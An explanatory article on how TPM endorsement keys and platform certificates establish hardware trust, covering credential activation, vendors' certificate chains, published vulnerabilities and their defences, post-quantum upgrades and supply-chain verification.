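# Endorsement keys, platform certificates and the manufacturers that vouch for trusted hardware

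## How an endorsement key proves that a TPM is genuine

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that holds cryptographic keys for a computer and reports on the computer's state. It can be a separate chip (a "discrete" TPM) or code that runs on the main processor (a "firmware" TPM). The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), a not-for-profit industry consortium, publishes the specifications. A TPM lets a remote party, called the verifier, find out which machine it is dealing with and what software that machine started. For example, an employer might check both before letting a laptop onto its network.

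The method uses key pairs, each made up of a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. In some pairs, the private key signs messages and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. In others, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the private key can decrypt it. A public key does not identify its owner, so an organisation called a certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a particular subject. The CA's own key usually has a certificate from a higher CA, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier has already accepted. A verifier that checks every signature in this chain can trust the key at the bottom as far as it trusts the root and every CA in between.

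A TPM's chain of trust starts with its endorsement key (EK), a key pair unique to that TPM. The maker of the TPM or of the computer usually signs the key's certificate during manufacture.

### Where the key comes from

Every TPM contains a large random number called the endorsement primary seed. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024) sets the rules for this seed. The 2024 text is the public-review draft of version 2.6, and individual clauses may have changed in the final 2.6, published that December, or in version 2.7, published in March 2026. The draft requires the seed to be at least twice as long as the security strength of any algorithm on the TPM, so a TPM with 128-bit security needs a seed of at least 256 bits. Either the TPM generates the seed itself or the manufacturer injects it at the factory, and no command can read it out.

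The TPM does not need to store the EK, because it can make the key again whenever software asks. The software sends the command TPM2_CreatePrimary with a template, a data structure that sets the algorithm, the key size and what the key may do. The TPM then computes

```
EK = KDF(endorsement seed, template)
```

where KDF is a key derivation function. The function is deterministic. No fresh randomness enters it, so the same seed and the same template give the same key pair every time. This holds even for RSA, whose private keys consist of large prime numbers: the derivation runs through the same candidates in the same order and stops at the same primes. A different template gives a different key, and the maker's certificate does not cover that one. TCG therefore publishes default templates, so that a laptop's software can rebuild in year five exactly the key that the maker certified in the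 factory. Since revision 1.38 of the TPM specification the command also mixes in any secret data that the caller supplies, and for a certified EK that field has to stay empty. The check at the end is simple. The software compares the public key that the TPM returns with the one in the certificate.

Most other keys in a TPM are not derived from a seed. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the main specification, limits seed derivation to "primary" keys. The command TPM2_Create instead uses the TPM's random number generator to produce a new key on every call.

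The TPM2_ChangeEPS command breaks the link between seed and certificate by overwriting the endorsement seed with a new random value. After that, no template can recreate the old EK. The old certificate still has a valid signature and may be years from expiry, but it certifies a key that no longer exists. This also undermines any platform certificate (the computer maker's signed statement of which TPM and parts a machine contains) that refers to the old one. A refurbisher may want to replace the seed, as may a maker who has just repaired a severe firmware flaw and wants to retire every EK that the flawed firmware could access. Makers of routers and servers want to keep the seed, because the device's identity depends on the EK. The computer's maker controls the authorisation that the command needs, and so decides whether the seed can ever change. The owner's ordinary reset command, TPM2_Clear,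 replaces a different seed, the one underlying the owner's storage keys, so a laptop's EK survives a change of owner.

### What the maker signs

An EK certificate is in the X.509 format, the same one that websites use. These are its main fields under the 2.6 draft:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The CA that vouches that the TPM is genuine and complies with the TPM 2.0 specification |
| Subject public key | The public half of the EK |
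| Subject alternative name | The TPM maker's registered identifier, the part number, and the firmware version at the time of signing |
| Validity | Typically 5 to 10 years for a PC; an end date in the year 9999 for devices meant to run indefinitely |
| Basic constraints | "CA = FALSE": the EK may not sign certificates for other keys |
| Key usage | Encryption or key agreement for an EK that decrypts; digital signature for an EK that signs |
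| Revocation addresses | Optional links to a revocation list or an online status service |

The certificate keeps the factory firmware version, which, as TCG points out, is out of date after the first update. It contains little about how secure the TPM is. Version 2.0 of the profile let makers add "security assertions", such as where the EK was generated and which security evaluations the TPM had passed. TCG now advises against including them, so a verifier who cares about evaluations has to look up the part number elsewhere. The certificate also doesn't identify the computer that the TPM is in.

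An issuer must not sign an endorsement key certificate unless it "is satisfied" that the public key came from TPM2_CreatePrimary on a TPM that meets the specification or, for a key made outside the chip, that the key was inserted using the process laid down in the TPM's security evaluation. The issuer largely decides how to establish this. A manufacturer can do so easily by reading the public key from its own chip on its own production line. A CA that signs later, for a TPM that has already left the factory, needs some other evidence that the TPM is genuine. TCG makes support for this late enrolment optional.

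The certificate is normally stored in the TPM's non-volatile memory, at an address that TCG has fixed. The traditional address is 0x01c00002 for an RSA-2048 key and 0x01c0000a for a key on the P-256 elliptic curve; newer key types have addresses from 0x01c00012 upwards. This memory is limited, so a TPM with several EKs may hold only some of their certificates. Makers may also store the chain's intermediate certificates there, but TCG forbids storing the root. It also warns verifiers not to fetch the root from a web link in the certificate, since an attacker could control that link. Verifiers must get the root separately to have a trusted basis for checking the chain.

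### Why the key on a laptop decrypts and does not sign

Signing with the EK, the obvious way to use a certified key, would make a personal device trackable, because the EK is unique to the TPM and lasts for years. Every service that received a signature would check it against the same public key, so any two services could compare records and discover that they had dealt with the same laptop.

The Trusted Computing Group recommends that on PCs and phones a certified EK be a restricted decryption key. The TPM signs with attestation keys (AKs) instead. It can create any number of AKs on request, so the owner can use a different one for each service. An attestation CA checks the EK certificate once, verifies that a given AK is in the same TPM, and signs a certificate for the AK that need not mention the EK. The services then receive only the AK and the CA's signature.

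This concentrates the privacy problem in the attestation CA but does not remove it. A CA that keeps records can still link every AK to its laptop, and if it shares those records, others can too. *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025), the Trusted Computing Group's guidance for verifiers, describes a partial remedy. The laptop sends its own EK certificate mixed in with other authentic ones, and the CA encrypts the same challenge to all of them. The CA learns that one of these TPMs answered but not which. The laptop needs a supply of other people's certificates for this, and the CA can no longer tell how many AKs a single TPM has collected. An owner can also disable the part of the TPM that contains the EK, which prevents any software from using the key or reading its public half from the TPM.

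The advice is the opposite for servers, routers and printers. These machines belong to an organisation rather than a person, and the organisation wants to tell them apart. Their EKs may therefore sign, which avoids the extra step of using an attestation key.

### Credential activation, step by step

Credential activation uses decryption to assure a verifier that an AK is in the same TPM as the EK, since an EK that can only decrypt cannot sign a statement to prove this. Suppose a laptop with an RSA-2048 EK from TCG's default template has just created an AK and asks an attestation CA, the verifier here, for an AK certificate.

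1. The laptop sends the EK certificate and the public area of the AK, which consists of the AK's public key and a list of its attributes.

2. The CA checks the certificate chain up to a root that it already holds. It also reads the AK's attributes. It wants to see that the key cannot leave the TPM ("fixedTPM"), that the TPM generated the private half, and that the key will sign only reports the TPM itself has produced ("restricted"). A key that someone made in software and imported cannot have fixedTPM set.

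3. The CA computes the AK's name, which is a hash of the public area with a short code for the hash algorithm in front. With SHA-256 that comes to 34 bytes. Since the hash covers the attributes too, the laptop cannot show the CA one set of attributes and load a key with another.

4. The CA draws a random 32-byte secret and, separately, a random seed (unrelated to the endorsement seed). It encrypts the seed to the EK, using RSA with OAEP padding and the label "IDENTITY". From the seed it derives two symmetric keys, encrypts the secret with one of them and computes an integrity check with the other. It sends the results to the laptop.

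5. The laptop passes them to its TPM with the command TPM2_ActivateCredential and points to two loaded keys, the EK and the AK. The TPM recovers the seed with the private half of the EK, takes the name of the AK that is actually loaded, and repeats the derivations. If the integrity check matches, it decrypts the secret and releases it.

6. The laptop returns the secret. The CA compares it with the original and, if the two agree, signs the AK certificate.

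The cryptography of steps 4 and 5 follows the Trusted Computing Group's library specification. For this EK, which uses SHA-256 and AES with 128-bit keys, the formulas are

```
symKey      = KDFa(SHA-256, seed, "STORAGE", name, NULL, 128)
encIdentity = AES-CFB(symKey, IV = 0, secret)
HMACkey     = KDFa(SHA-256, seed, "INTEGRITY", NULL, NULL, 256)
outerHMAC   = HMAC-SHA-256(HMACkey, encIdentity || name)
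```

The sign || means "followed by", and an HMAC is a checksum that only someone with the key can compute. KDFa is itself built from HMAC:

```
KDFa output = HMAC(seed, 1 || label || 00 || context || length)
```

Here the context is the name in the first formula and empty in the third, and the length is the number of bits wanted. One round yields 256 bits, which is enough for either key. A longer output would need more rounds, with the counter set to 2, 3 and so on. Both keys come from the same seed, but they differ because their labels differ.

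The AK is bound to the EK because the AK's name is used in both the derivation of the encryption key and the integrity check. An attacker who has only copied a genuine EK certificate cannot decrypt the seed. If the attacker has a genuine TPM but keeps the AK in a second one, the first TPM can recover the seed but has no loaded key with the right name, so the integrity check fails and the TPM releases nothing. An attacker who makes the AK in ordinary software has to present it without fixedTPM, so the CA rejects it at step 2.

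The CA doesn't need a TPM to prepare the challenge. The tutorial page *TPM2 MakeCredential* lists three inputs: a public key to encrypt to, a small secret and the name of the other key. The manual page *tpm2_makecredential(1)*, which documents an open-source command-line tool, gives a one-line example with the secret "12345678", which no real CA should use. In a variant with one fewer round trip, the CA signs the AK certificate immediately, encrypts it under the secret and sends it along with the challenge, so that only the right TPM can unlock the certificate.

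### What success proves

When the CA receives the correct secret, it knows that something used the private half of this EK, and did so for a loaded key with this exact name. If the issuer of the EK certificate certifies only EKs that belong to genuine TPMs, and the TPM behaves as specified, both keys are in the same genuine TPM.

The second condition matters because the TPM checks the name in a few lines of firmware, which can contain mistakes. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library v184* (August 2026) disclosed that TCG's own reference code for TPM2_ActivateCredential did not check whether the object in the AK's place was a key. It could also be a "sequence object", the working state of an unfinished hash computation. The repair adds one condition. Repaired TPMs may also accept the label "IDENTITY2" in place of "IDENTITY", so verifiers can test for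 the repair by sending a challenge with the new label. A TPM that can decrypt the challenge has the repair, but one that cannot may still have it, because support for the label is optional.

Activation also doesn't show the verifier which firmware the TPM is running. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 guidance describes a different exchange that does. The verifier makes a one-time HMAC key and encrypts it to the EK. The TPM imports that key and uses it to certify the AK, in a structure that contains both the AK's name and the current firmware version. The verifier keeps a copy of the HMAC key, so it can check the result and reject firmware versions with known flaws. The exchange needs no more network messages than ordinary activation. However, the firmware reports its own version, so compromised firmware could misreport it. Newer TPMs can address this with firmware-limited EKs, which change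 whenever the firmware changes.

Successful activation also doesn't show which computer the TPM is in. The software that talks to the CA could forward the challenge to a TPM in another machine and pass the answer back, and the CA would receive a valid reply. The platform certificate is meant to bind a TPM to a particular computer. Activation doesn't show what software the machine started either. The AK signs reports about that later, and activation only gives a verifier reason to trust the AK.

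### Quantum-resistant keys

A sufficiently large quantum computer could derive the private half of an RSA or elliptic-curve key from the public half. An EK's public half is in a certificate that many people may have copied, and anyone who derived the private half could answer activation challenges in software. An attestation CA would then certify any AK they named. Expiry dates would not help much, because some PC certificates are valid for ten years and some server certificates do not expire until the year 9999.

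In March 2026 the Trusted Computing Group released version 1.85 of the TPM 2.0 specification, which adds two algorithms that the US standards agency NIST has standardised to resist quantum attack. ML-KEM is for endorsement keys, which are still used for decryption, and ML-DSA is for attestation keys, which are still used for signing. With ML-KEM, a sender uses the public key to produce a random shared value and a ciphertext, from which the holder of the private key recovers the value. Credential activation needs little more than this, because delivering the seed is its only public-key step and quantum computers threaten AES and HMAC far less. ML-KEM also prevents an adversary from recording the encrypted traffic today and decrypting it later with a quantum computer.

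The new keys are large. An ML-KEM public key takes 800, 1,184 or 1,568 bytes depending on its strength, according to Arm's programming documentation, compared with 256 for an RSA-2048 key and 64 for a P-256 key. To accommodate them, version 1.07 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*, which sets out what a TPM in a PC must support, allows larger transfers between the TPM and the rest of the machine. It also defines which ML-KEM endorsement certificates a TPM must have. The Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) confirms that support for ML-DSA is mandatory from the same version.

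Some TPMs already in use may not be upgradable to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) calls a TPM "PQC-ready" if it fully meets profile 1.07, and "PQC-upgradable" if a secure update in the field can bring it up to that profile. The update process must itself be quantum-safe, which may exclude many older TPMs. If a TPM checks new firmware against an RSA or elliptic-curve signature, an attacker who can forge the signature can install their own firmware, and an update can't replace a check built into unchangeable memory. Field upgrades were also optional in the Trusted Computing Group's 2019 specification, and a chip designed around 256-byte keys may lack the memory for much larger ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* reported in August 2026 that some TPMs on the market still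 had no quantum-safe option. That month, TCG had not yet opened its certification programme for those that did.

Even after a successful upgrade, the new key has no certificate. An updated TPM could derive an ML-KEM key from its existing endorsement seed, but the factory certificate covers only the old public key, so someone must certify the new one. The maker could do this after using credential activation with the old EK to check that the new key belongs to the same TPM. That check is reliable only until someone can break the old EK, and the maker must replace its own signing keys, from the root down, on the same timetable.

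## The companies that sign the certificates, and what happens when keys fail

A verifier needs a different root certificate for each TPM vendor, because the Trusted Computing Group writes the rules for EK certificates but runs no common root. The group's 2024 profile makes each vendor responsible for giving verifiers the means to check its certificate chain. The table compares five vendors, and its chain lengths include the root and the EK certificate.

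| Maker | Who holds the root | Certificates in the chain | When the TPM gets its certificate | Where a verifier gets the CA certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STMicroelectronics (ST) | GlobalSign, for most products | 4 under GlobalSign | During manufacture | GlobalSign's and ST's websites |
| Nuvoton | Nuvoton | 2 on older chips, 3 on newer ones | During manufacture | Nuvoton's website |
| Infineon | Infineon | 3 | During manufacture | Infineon's website |
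| Intel (firmware TPMs) | Intel | Varies with the processor generation | Before 11th-generation Core, from an online service; since then, from a CA inside the processor | Intel's website and, on newer processors, partly the TPM's own memory |
| AMD (firmware TPMs) | AMD | 3 | From an online service, on first use | AMD's website |

STMicroelectronics (ST) runs its own certificate authority (CA), and GlobalSign, an independent commercial CA, signs ST's root certificate for most products, according to ST's *ST Trusted Platform Module (TPM) endorsement key (EK) certificates* (2025). GlobalSign has also audited ST's signing operation, but a verifier still relies on ST alone for the claim that a given key belongs to a genuine chip. Below the root, ST has separate intermediate CAs for different products, firmware revisions and key types, and one labeled "for CISCO". ST publishes the roots for its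 newest line, STSAFE, on its own website.

Nuvoton signs its own root certificates. *Nuvoton Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Endorsement Key (EK) Certificate Chain* (Cohen, 2020), which Nuvoton revised until August 2023, lists seventeen, nine for TPM 2.0 and eight for the older TPM 1.2. On older chips a root signs each EK certificate directly, so Nuvoton has to use the root's private key for every chip. On the newer NPCT7xx chips the root signs certificates for four intermediate CAs, which sign the EK certificates. Nuvoton can then keep the root key offline and, if someone steals an intermediate's key, give up only that intermediate.

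Each of Infineon's intermediate CAs serves a particular product and firmware version, according to the company's *OPTIGA™ TPM & OPTIGA™ Trust certificates*. A verifier downloads the right CA certificate by putting the CA's three-digit number into a web address. One chip can have several certificates. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2026) reports that two current models leave the factory with an endorsement seed, one RSA endorsement key, two elliptic-curve endorsement keys and a certificate for each key.

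Intel and AMD build their firmware TPMs into processors. An online certificate service works only while the machine has a connection and the company keeps the service running. Intel's newer processors avoid this dependence, but they put the private key of the last CA in the chain inside a product the customer owns, where an attacker with physical access can try to extract it.

### How verifiers put their lists together

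Without a common root, every verifier has to decide which TPM makers to trust and collect their certificates. Microsoft publishes a package of these makers' root and intermediate certificates for Windows Server, and administrators can remove the makers they don't want before installing it. This saves work, but administrators then depend on Microsoft to keep the package complete.

A genuine TPM can fail the check because the verifier's list is out of date. Nuvoton added its new root and intermediates to its document in May 2023. A verifier relying on a copy of the 2022 edition could not link a newer NPCT7xx certificate to a trusted root, even though the certificate was validly signed.

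Printing errors can have the same effect. Cohen gives the same fingerprint for two of the four intermediate CAs, although their keys differ. A fingerprint is a hash of the whole certificate, so at least one of the two must be wrong. A verifier that checked its downloaded certificates against the printed fingerprints would reject a genuine CA and every TPM that CA had certified.

### Keys made outside the chip

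Many discrete TPMs hold a private key that was generated outside the chip, although an EK certificate implies that the key exists only in the TPM. A small chip takes seconds on average, and sometimes minutes, to find the large primes for an RSA key, and a whole production batch has to wait for its slowest chip. Makers can avoid the delay by generating the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a fast and well-guarded machine for handling keys, and loading them into the chips. TCG originally required generation on the chip but later relaxed the rule.

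*TPMScan*, a 2024 study by Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, found traces of this in the public keys. The researchers collected data over seven years from 78 firmware versions by six vendors (Infineon, Nuvoton, ST, Intel, AMD and Microsoft). An RSA public key contains the product of two primes. Programs choose these primes in different ways, which affects how often each value of the product's first byte occurs. The researchers therefore had each TPM generate about 1,000 ordinary RSA keys and recorded those first bytes. If an EK began with a byte that none of the chip's own keys began with, they concluded that something other than the chip had made it.

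The evidence is strongest for Infineon. For one firmware version the researchers had 225 EKs, enough to compare whole distributions, and the EKs followed a clearly different pattern from the keys made on the chip. The pattern matched that of a particular HSM, the Utimaco Security Server Se50. Storage root keys, which the TPM must make itself, did not deviate from the on-chip pattern. This counts against another possible explanation, that TPMs use a different method for keys derived from a seed.

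The study found one Nuvoton EK with an impossible first byte and none from Intel, AMD or ST. The ST result is weak evidence that the chip generates its own keys, because the researchers had only seven ST keys and, according to ST's own certification documents, an HSM generates them. The test can miss HSM-generated keys if the HSM and the chip produce similar first bytes. For example, if 90% of an HSM's keys begin with a byte that the chip also produces, the chance that all seven keys look normal is 0.9⁷, or about 48%.

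The AMD sample was even smaller, with four EKs. For AMD and Intel, the better argument is that a main processor generates RSA keys quickly, so the manufacturer has little reason to generate them elsewhere. The sample of 39 Intel keys adds some support.

A verifier therefore trusts the factory's HSM and whatever carried the keys to the chips, as well as the TPM, though none of this means that the keys have leaked. The certificate normally does not record where the key was generated.

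Svenda and colleagues raise a related doubt about Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed and that AMD and others build into their main processors. One AMD chip with Pluton was far slower than older AMD firmware TPMs at almost everything except generating RSA keys, which took a median of 414 milliseconds. Generating them took 2,129 milliseconds with Microsoft's own Pluton firmware on another AMD chip. The researchers suggest that AMD's version may generate RSA keys outside the Pluton processor, where other code might more easily read them, but they could not confirm this from outside.

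### A signing key from nine signatures

The same study found a flaw in three Intel firmware versions that let anyone compute a signing key from nine of its signatures. ECDSA, the usual signature method for elliptic-curve keys, needs a fresh secret number, called a nonce, for every signature:

```
s = (e + r·x) / k   (mod n)
```

Here x is the private key, k is the nonce, e is a hash of the signed message, r and s make up the signature, and n is a public constant. Someone who learns k can solve the equation for x. On the flawed firmware the lowest 32 bits of k were always the same, so each signature revealed 32 bits of information about the key. Recovering a 256-bit key therefore takes at least 256 / 32 = 8 signatures. Svenda and colleagues recovered a key from nine signatures, using a standard algorithm for this kind of problem.

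The flaw affects elliptic-curve keys that signed with ECDSA or the similar Schnorr method on that firmware. These include attestation keys and any EK that the owner of a server or router uses for signing. The usual EK on a PC only decrypts, so it produces no signatures to attack. RSA keys are also unaffected because they don't use nonces in this way.

A service that has received nine reports signed with a laptop's attestation key has enough information to forge another. Updating the firmware doesn't prevent this, because the old signatures still exist. The owner has to create a new attestation key after the update, and the attestation CA has to certify it and withdraw the old certificate. Few owners would have known to create a new key. Intel's later firmware no longer has the flaw, but Intel had published no notice about it, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had fixed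 it silently or removed it by accident.

### Other failures, and which certificates they undermine

In 2017, researchers published ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon chips chose RSA primes. It made it practical to compute a private key from the public key, which anyone can read in a certificate. Keys made on the affected TPMs had a recognisable mathematical fingerprint. The two EKs that Svenda and colleagues obtained from TPMs with the affected firmware did not have it, because they had been generated outside the chip and so avoided the flaw. Attestation keys had no such protection, since the TPM makes them itself. A CA could run credential activation correctly, with a genuine TPM and a sound EK, and still certify an RSA attestation key that an attacker could break.

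TPM-Fail, which a different group published in 2020, exposed elliptic-curve signing keys in certain Intel firmware TPMs and ST chips. It undermines the same certificates as the nine-signature flaw but takes more work, because the attacker must time about 1,300 signatures as the TPM makes them.

The faulTPM attack of 2023 does more damage because it exposes the entire internal state of the firmware TPM in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors, including the secrets behind the EK. An attacker who has compromised one such TPM can answer activation challenges in software for any number of fake attestation keys, and the EK certificate still passes every check. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a stranger on the internet can't carry it out, but a laptop's owner can use it to deceive a verifier.

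In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group disclosed two flaws in the reference code that TPM makers can use to build their firmware, both described in its *Extended VRT10-11 Guidance* (2026). The first is the missing object check in credential activation. It also affects TPM2_Certify, which an attacker can use to certify a key when only the public half is in the TPM. The second flaw is that the time RSA decryption takes depends on secret data. By sending the TPM chosen messages and timing the answers, an attacker can decrypt a challenge that a CA has encrypted to the RSA EK. The attacker does not obtain the EK, so they need access to a genuine TPM during each forgery.

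Either flaw can lead a CA to certify a key that no TPM protects. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) notes that the attacker needs privileged access to the TPM's commands. An ordinary user whose machine is otherwise secure is therefore in less danger. The requirement offers less protection in remote attestation, where the verifier is often trying to find out whether the person in control of the machine is lying.

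*AMD schließt kritische TPM-Lücken in etlichen Ryzen-CPUs* (Schräer, 2026) reported that AMD's firmware TPMs had both flaws, from Ryzen 3000 to current Ryzen AI chips. AMD made fixes available in May, according to TechSpot's *AMD's TPM implementation includes two high-severity flaws* (2026), but users get them through the makers of their motherboards and computers.

### What security certification covered

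Many of the flawed TPMs had passed an independent security evaluation. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, a laboratory tests a product against a published list of security claims, and a national body certifies the result. TPM makers usually aim for the EAL4+ level. Svenda and colleagues found 58 Common Criteria certificates for TPM 2.0 products, all at that level, and 27 certificates under FIPS 140, the US and Canadian scheme. None covered an Intel or AMD firmware TPM or a Pluton-based one.

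The ROCA and TPM-Fail flaws affected products with EAL4+ certificates. A certified Nuvoton chip also produced Schnorr signatures using nonces whose top bit never changed. One fixed bit is too little for a practical attack, but Svenda and colleagues argue that testing should have caught it, since a simple count over the signatures reveals it. Judging what evaluators do catch is harder, because a flaw that a maker fixes before certification need not appear in any public report.

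Evaluators for the 2026 Infineon certificate, for example, attacked the chips with lasers and measured their power use and electromagnetic emissions, and no attack of "moderate" strength succeeded. The certificate applies to only one firmware version of each model. The version number that the chip reports includes its certification status, so software can tell whether an update has taken it outside the certified state. However, the evaluation assumes that the EK and attestation certificates are created "by trustworthy procedures", which BSI lists among the conditions that the chip's surroundings must meet. A Common Criteria certificate for the chip therefore doesn't establish that the CA behind its EK certificate is sound.

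### Revocation and reissue

When a key fails, the usual remedy is to revoke its certificate. The issuer puts the certificate's serial number on a public list or reports the revocation through an online status service. TCG makes both methods optional for EK certificates, and its profile gives no procedure for recovering from the theft of a CA's own key.

The damage from a stolen CA key depends on how the certificate chain is structured. If someone stole the key of an older Nuvoton root, verifiers would have to stop trusting that root and reject every TPM certified under it. A stolen key from one of ST's or Infineon's intermediate CAs would affect only the products that CA serves.

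Revocation works poorly against attacks on single machines. With the faulTPM attack, AMD cannot tell which processors an attacker has compromised. It could revoke a certificate after noticing misuse, or revoke the certificates of two whole processor generations, which would lock out honest owners. A verifier can instead refuse firmware versions with known flaws, but it needs a complete list of them, and Svenda and colleagues found that vendors' security bulletins often left out affected versions. Nuvoton, for example, did not report that a timing leak also affected earlier firmware and other signature methods.

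Most of the defences against the 2026 flaws are on the verifier's side. To counter the object flaw, the Trusted Computing Group recommends the exchange in which the TPM certifies the attestation key with a one-time HMAC key from the verifier. The verifier should also compare the "name" and "qualifiedName" fields in the result. If they are identical, the certified object is not inside the TPM.

The timing flaw affects only RSA, so the simplest answer is to use an elliptic-curve EK. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) has required PC TPMs to come with certificates for elliptic-curve EKs since 2020. An older TPM may not have one, in which case the verifier can rely on the RSA EK one last time to establish trust in a new elliptic-curve key. TCG calls this a "leap of faith", because an attacker may already be exploiting the flaw at that moment. An IT department can reduce the risk by switching keys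 on its own premises while installing the update.

A verifier that must keep using RSA can set a time limit for answering the challenge. The attack needs about one decryption for each bit it recovers. If the TPM takes 100 milliseconds per decryption, a limit of 100 seconds allows 1,000 decryptions, enough to recover fewer than half of the 2,048 bits in the padded challenge.

The time limit matters for the firmware check too. During the check, the verifier encrypts the HMAC key to the EK, and Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) lists such imported keys among the data an attacker can decrypt. Anyone who obtains the HMAC key can sign a statement reporting any firmware version, including the repaired one. With an RSA EK and no time limit, the reported version is therefore poor evidence that the TPM no longer has the timing flaw.

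### Firmware-limited endorsement keys

Firmware-limited EKs, which TCG added to the TPM specification in 2024, give a verifier evidence of the current firmware without relying on that firmware to report honestly. They divide the TPM into its main firmware and a small bootloader that starts it. In outline, the derivation is

```
firmware secret      = KDF(bootloader secret, hash of the firmware)
firmware-limited EK  = KDF(firmware secret, template)
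```

Before the firmware runs, the bootloader hashes it, combines the hash with a secret that only the bootloader can access, and passes the result to the firmware, which derives the EK from it. The bootloader then acts as a small CA and signs a certificate containing the new public key and the firmware's hash. The TPM's maker has certified the bootloader's signing key, so this certificate chains to the maker's root.

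A firmware update changes the hash, and so changes the EK. The old firmware could not have leaked the new key, because it never had the secret the key is derived from. If an attacker reinstalls the old firmware, the TPM goes back to the old EK, which a verifier can reject if that version is known to be flawed. Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* presents this as a way for administrators to check remotely that an update has been installed.

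The method works only on TPMs that have such a bootloader and a certified key for it. It moves trust into the bootloader, so a flaw there, or a physical attack that extracts its secret, defeats the scheme for every firmware version. The verifier still needs a way to tell which versions are safe, and new firmware can have new flaws. The firmware-limited EK is also a poor long-term identity because it changes with each update, so a verifier that relies on it alone can't recognise a router after an update. The verifier can check the ordinary EK as well, but the flawed firmware was able to use that key.

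## How platform certificates follow a machine through the supply chain

A genuine TPM doesn't prove that a new server is the one the buyer ordered. Someone could have replaced parts in transit or moved the TPM into a different machine. The Trusted Computing Group's 2025 guidance for verifiers relies on the platform certificate to address this problem.

A platform certificate, usually signed by the computer's maker, refers to the TPM's EK certificate and gives the machine's maker, model and version. It can also include the machine's serial number and a list of its parts, with the maker, model and serial number of each part and the network address of any network card. A company that knows the serial numbers of the servers it bought can then look up which TPM belongs in each one.

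The parts list is optional. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* version 1.1 (2020) requires the reference to the EK certificate but lets the issuer omit the list, which it classes among properties that are "not security related". A certificate without the list still ties the TPM to a machine, but it can't show that a drive has been swapped.

As with EK certificates, the verifier relies on the issuer's statement being accurate. If a counterfeit memory module reached the production line unnoticed, the manufacturer would sign a component list that included it, and every later check would confirm that the module was still there.

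A platform certificate normally stays valid for the life of the machine. The maker can revoke it if someone compromises the CA, or if a repair replaces the TPM or its endorsement key.

### The current profile and its predecessors

The Trusted Computing Group published the current profile, version 2.1, in January 2026. It allows two forms of certificate. A key certificate contains a public key and a description of the machine. An attribute certificate has no key and attaches the description to another certificate, such as the EK certificate. The attribute form is meant for machines whose description and key have different lifetimes. A server's EK may last ten years while its memory changes in the second year, so the issuer needs to be able to update the description without replacing the key's certificate. The key form makes more sense for a sealed device whose parts stay the same for as long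 as the key does.

Any entity may issue a platform certificate under version 2.1, and each verifier decides which issuers to accept. The machine's identity can now come from DICE instead of a TPM. DICE is a scheme that gives small devices a cryptographic identity with very little hardware.

| Version | Forms | Kinds of certificate | Parts list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (January 2018) | Key and attribute | Base only | Basic list |
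| 1.1 (April 2020) | Attribute only | Base and delta | Adds a code for each part's type and a link to the part's own platform certificate |
| 2.0 (July 2024) and 2.1 (January 2026) | Key and attribute | Base, delta and "rebase", which sets a new baseline | Describes the machine and its parts through "traits" |

TCG dropped the key form in version 1.1 as redundant and later brought it back. The links in version 1.1 allow a tree of certificates, so the maker of a storage enclosure can list the drives inside it and the server's maker can refer to that list. In the 2.x versions, a trait is a single fact, such as a serial number, labelled with its category and the registry it follows. *Which Spec Version?*, from the US National Security Agency (NSA), treats 2.0 and 2.1 as one family because they share this list format. The NSA also maintains a tool for creating platform certificates. The tool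 can convert a 2.x list for an older verifier, but some details have no older equivalent.

The same drive may appear under different names depending on which software interface reports it, and a verifier that compared those names would reject a legitimate machine. The issuer therefore specifies a registry to indicate how it collected the information, so the verifier can read the part the same way. Version 2.1 has four registries. One is TCG's own, and the others cover storage devices, PCIe cards, and SMBIOS, a standard table in which a computer's firmware describes its hardware.

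The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Component Class Registry* (2023) gives each type of part a four-byte code. The first two bytes give the category and the last two the type, so 0x00010006 is a GPU in the microprocessor category. The registry describes GPUs as serving graphics, computing and artificial intelligence. An issuer may give only the category, listing a CPU as a "general processor", and verifiers have to allow for that.

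A match proves more when the entries are more detailed. The sample list for an Asus laptop in NSA's *Tutorial* includes the laptop's serial number and firmware version. The entry for the drive has a maker code and a model number but no serial number, so any other drive of that model would match.

### From the factory to the data centre

Suppose a manufacturer builds a server with network card N1 and drive D1. (Each label stands for the component's manufacturer, model and serial number.) A reseller then fits a faster network card, N2, before delivery.

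1. At the factory, the maker reads the EK certificate from the TPM, takes an inventory of the parts and signs the base platform certificate. Its list includes N1 and D1.

2. The reseller swaps the cards and signs a delta platform certificate. This refers to the base certificate and records only the change: N1 removed, N2 added. Under the 2020 rules, the delta must have the same machine details and expiry date as the base. The reseller must not replace the TPM or reset its endorsement seed.

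3. The buyer's verifier uses credential activation to check that the server can use a genuine TPM, and confirms that the base certificate refers to that TPM's EK certificate. It checks the base certificate's signature up to the maker's root and the delta's signature up to the reseller's.

4. The verifier works out what should be in the machine:

```
expected parts = base list − parts removed + parts added
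```

5. Software on the server reads the installed parts, and the verifier compares them with the expected ones.

| What happened on the way | Expected | Reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reseller's recorded change | N2, D1 | N2, D1 | Match |
| Someone also replaced the drive and recorded nothing | N2, D1 | N2, D7 | Mismatch on the drive |
| Someone also fitted a counterfeit drive that reports D1's details | N2, D1 | N2, D1 | Match |

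The buyer can't tell from the mismatch why the drive is different. A thief may have taken the original, or a technician may have replaced a faulty drive without issuing a certificate. If the buyer investigates and accepts the new drive, they can sign a delta certificate of their own, and the next check will pass.

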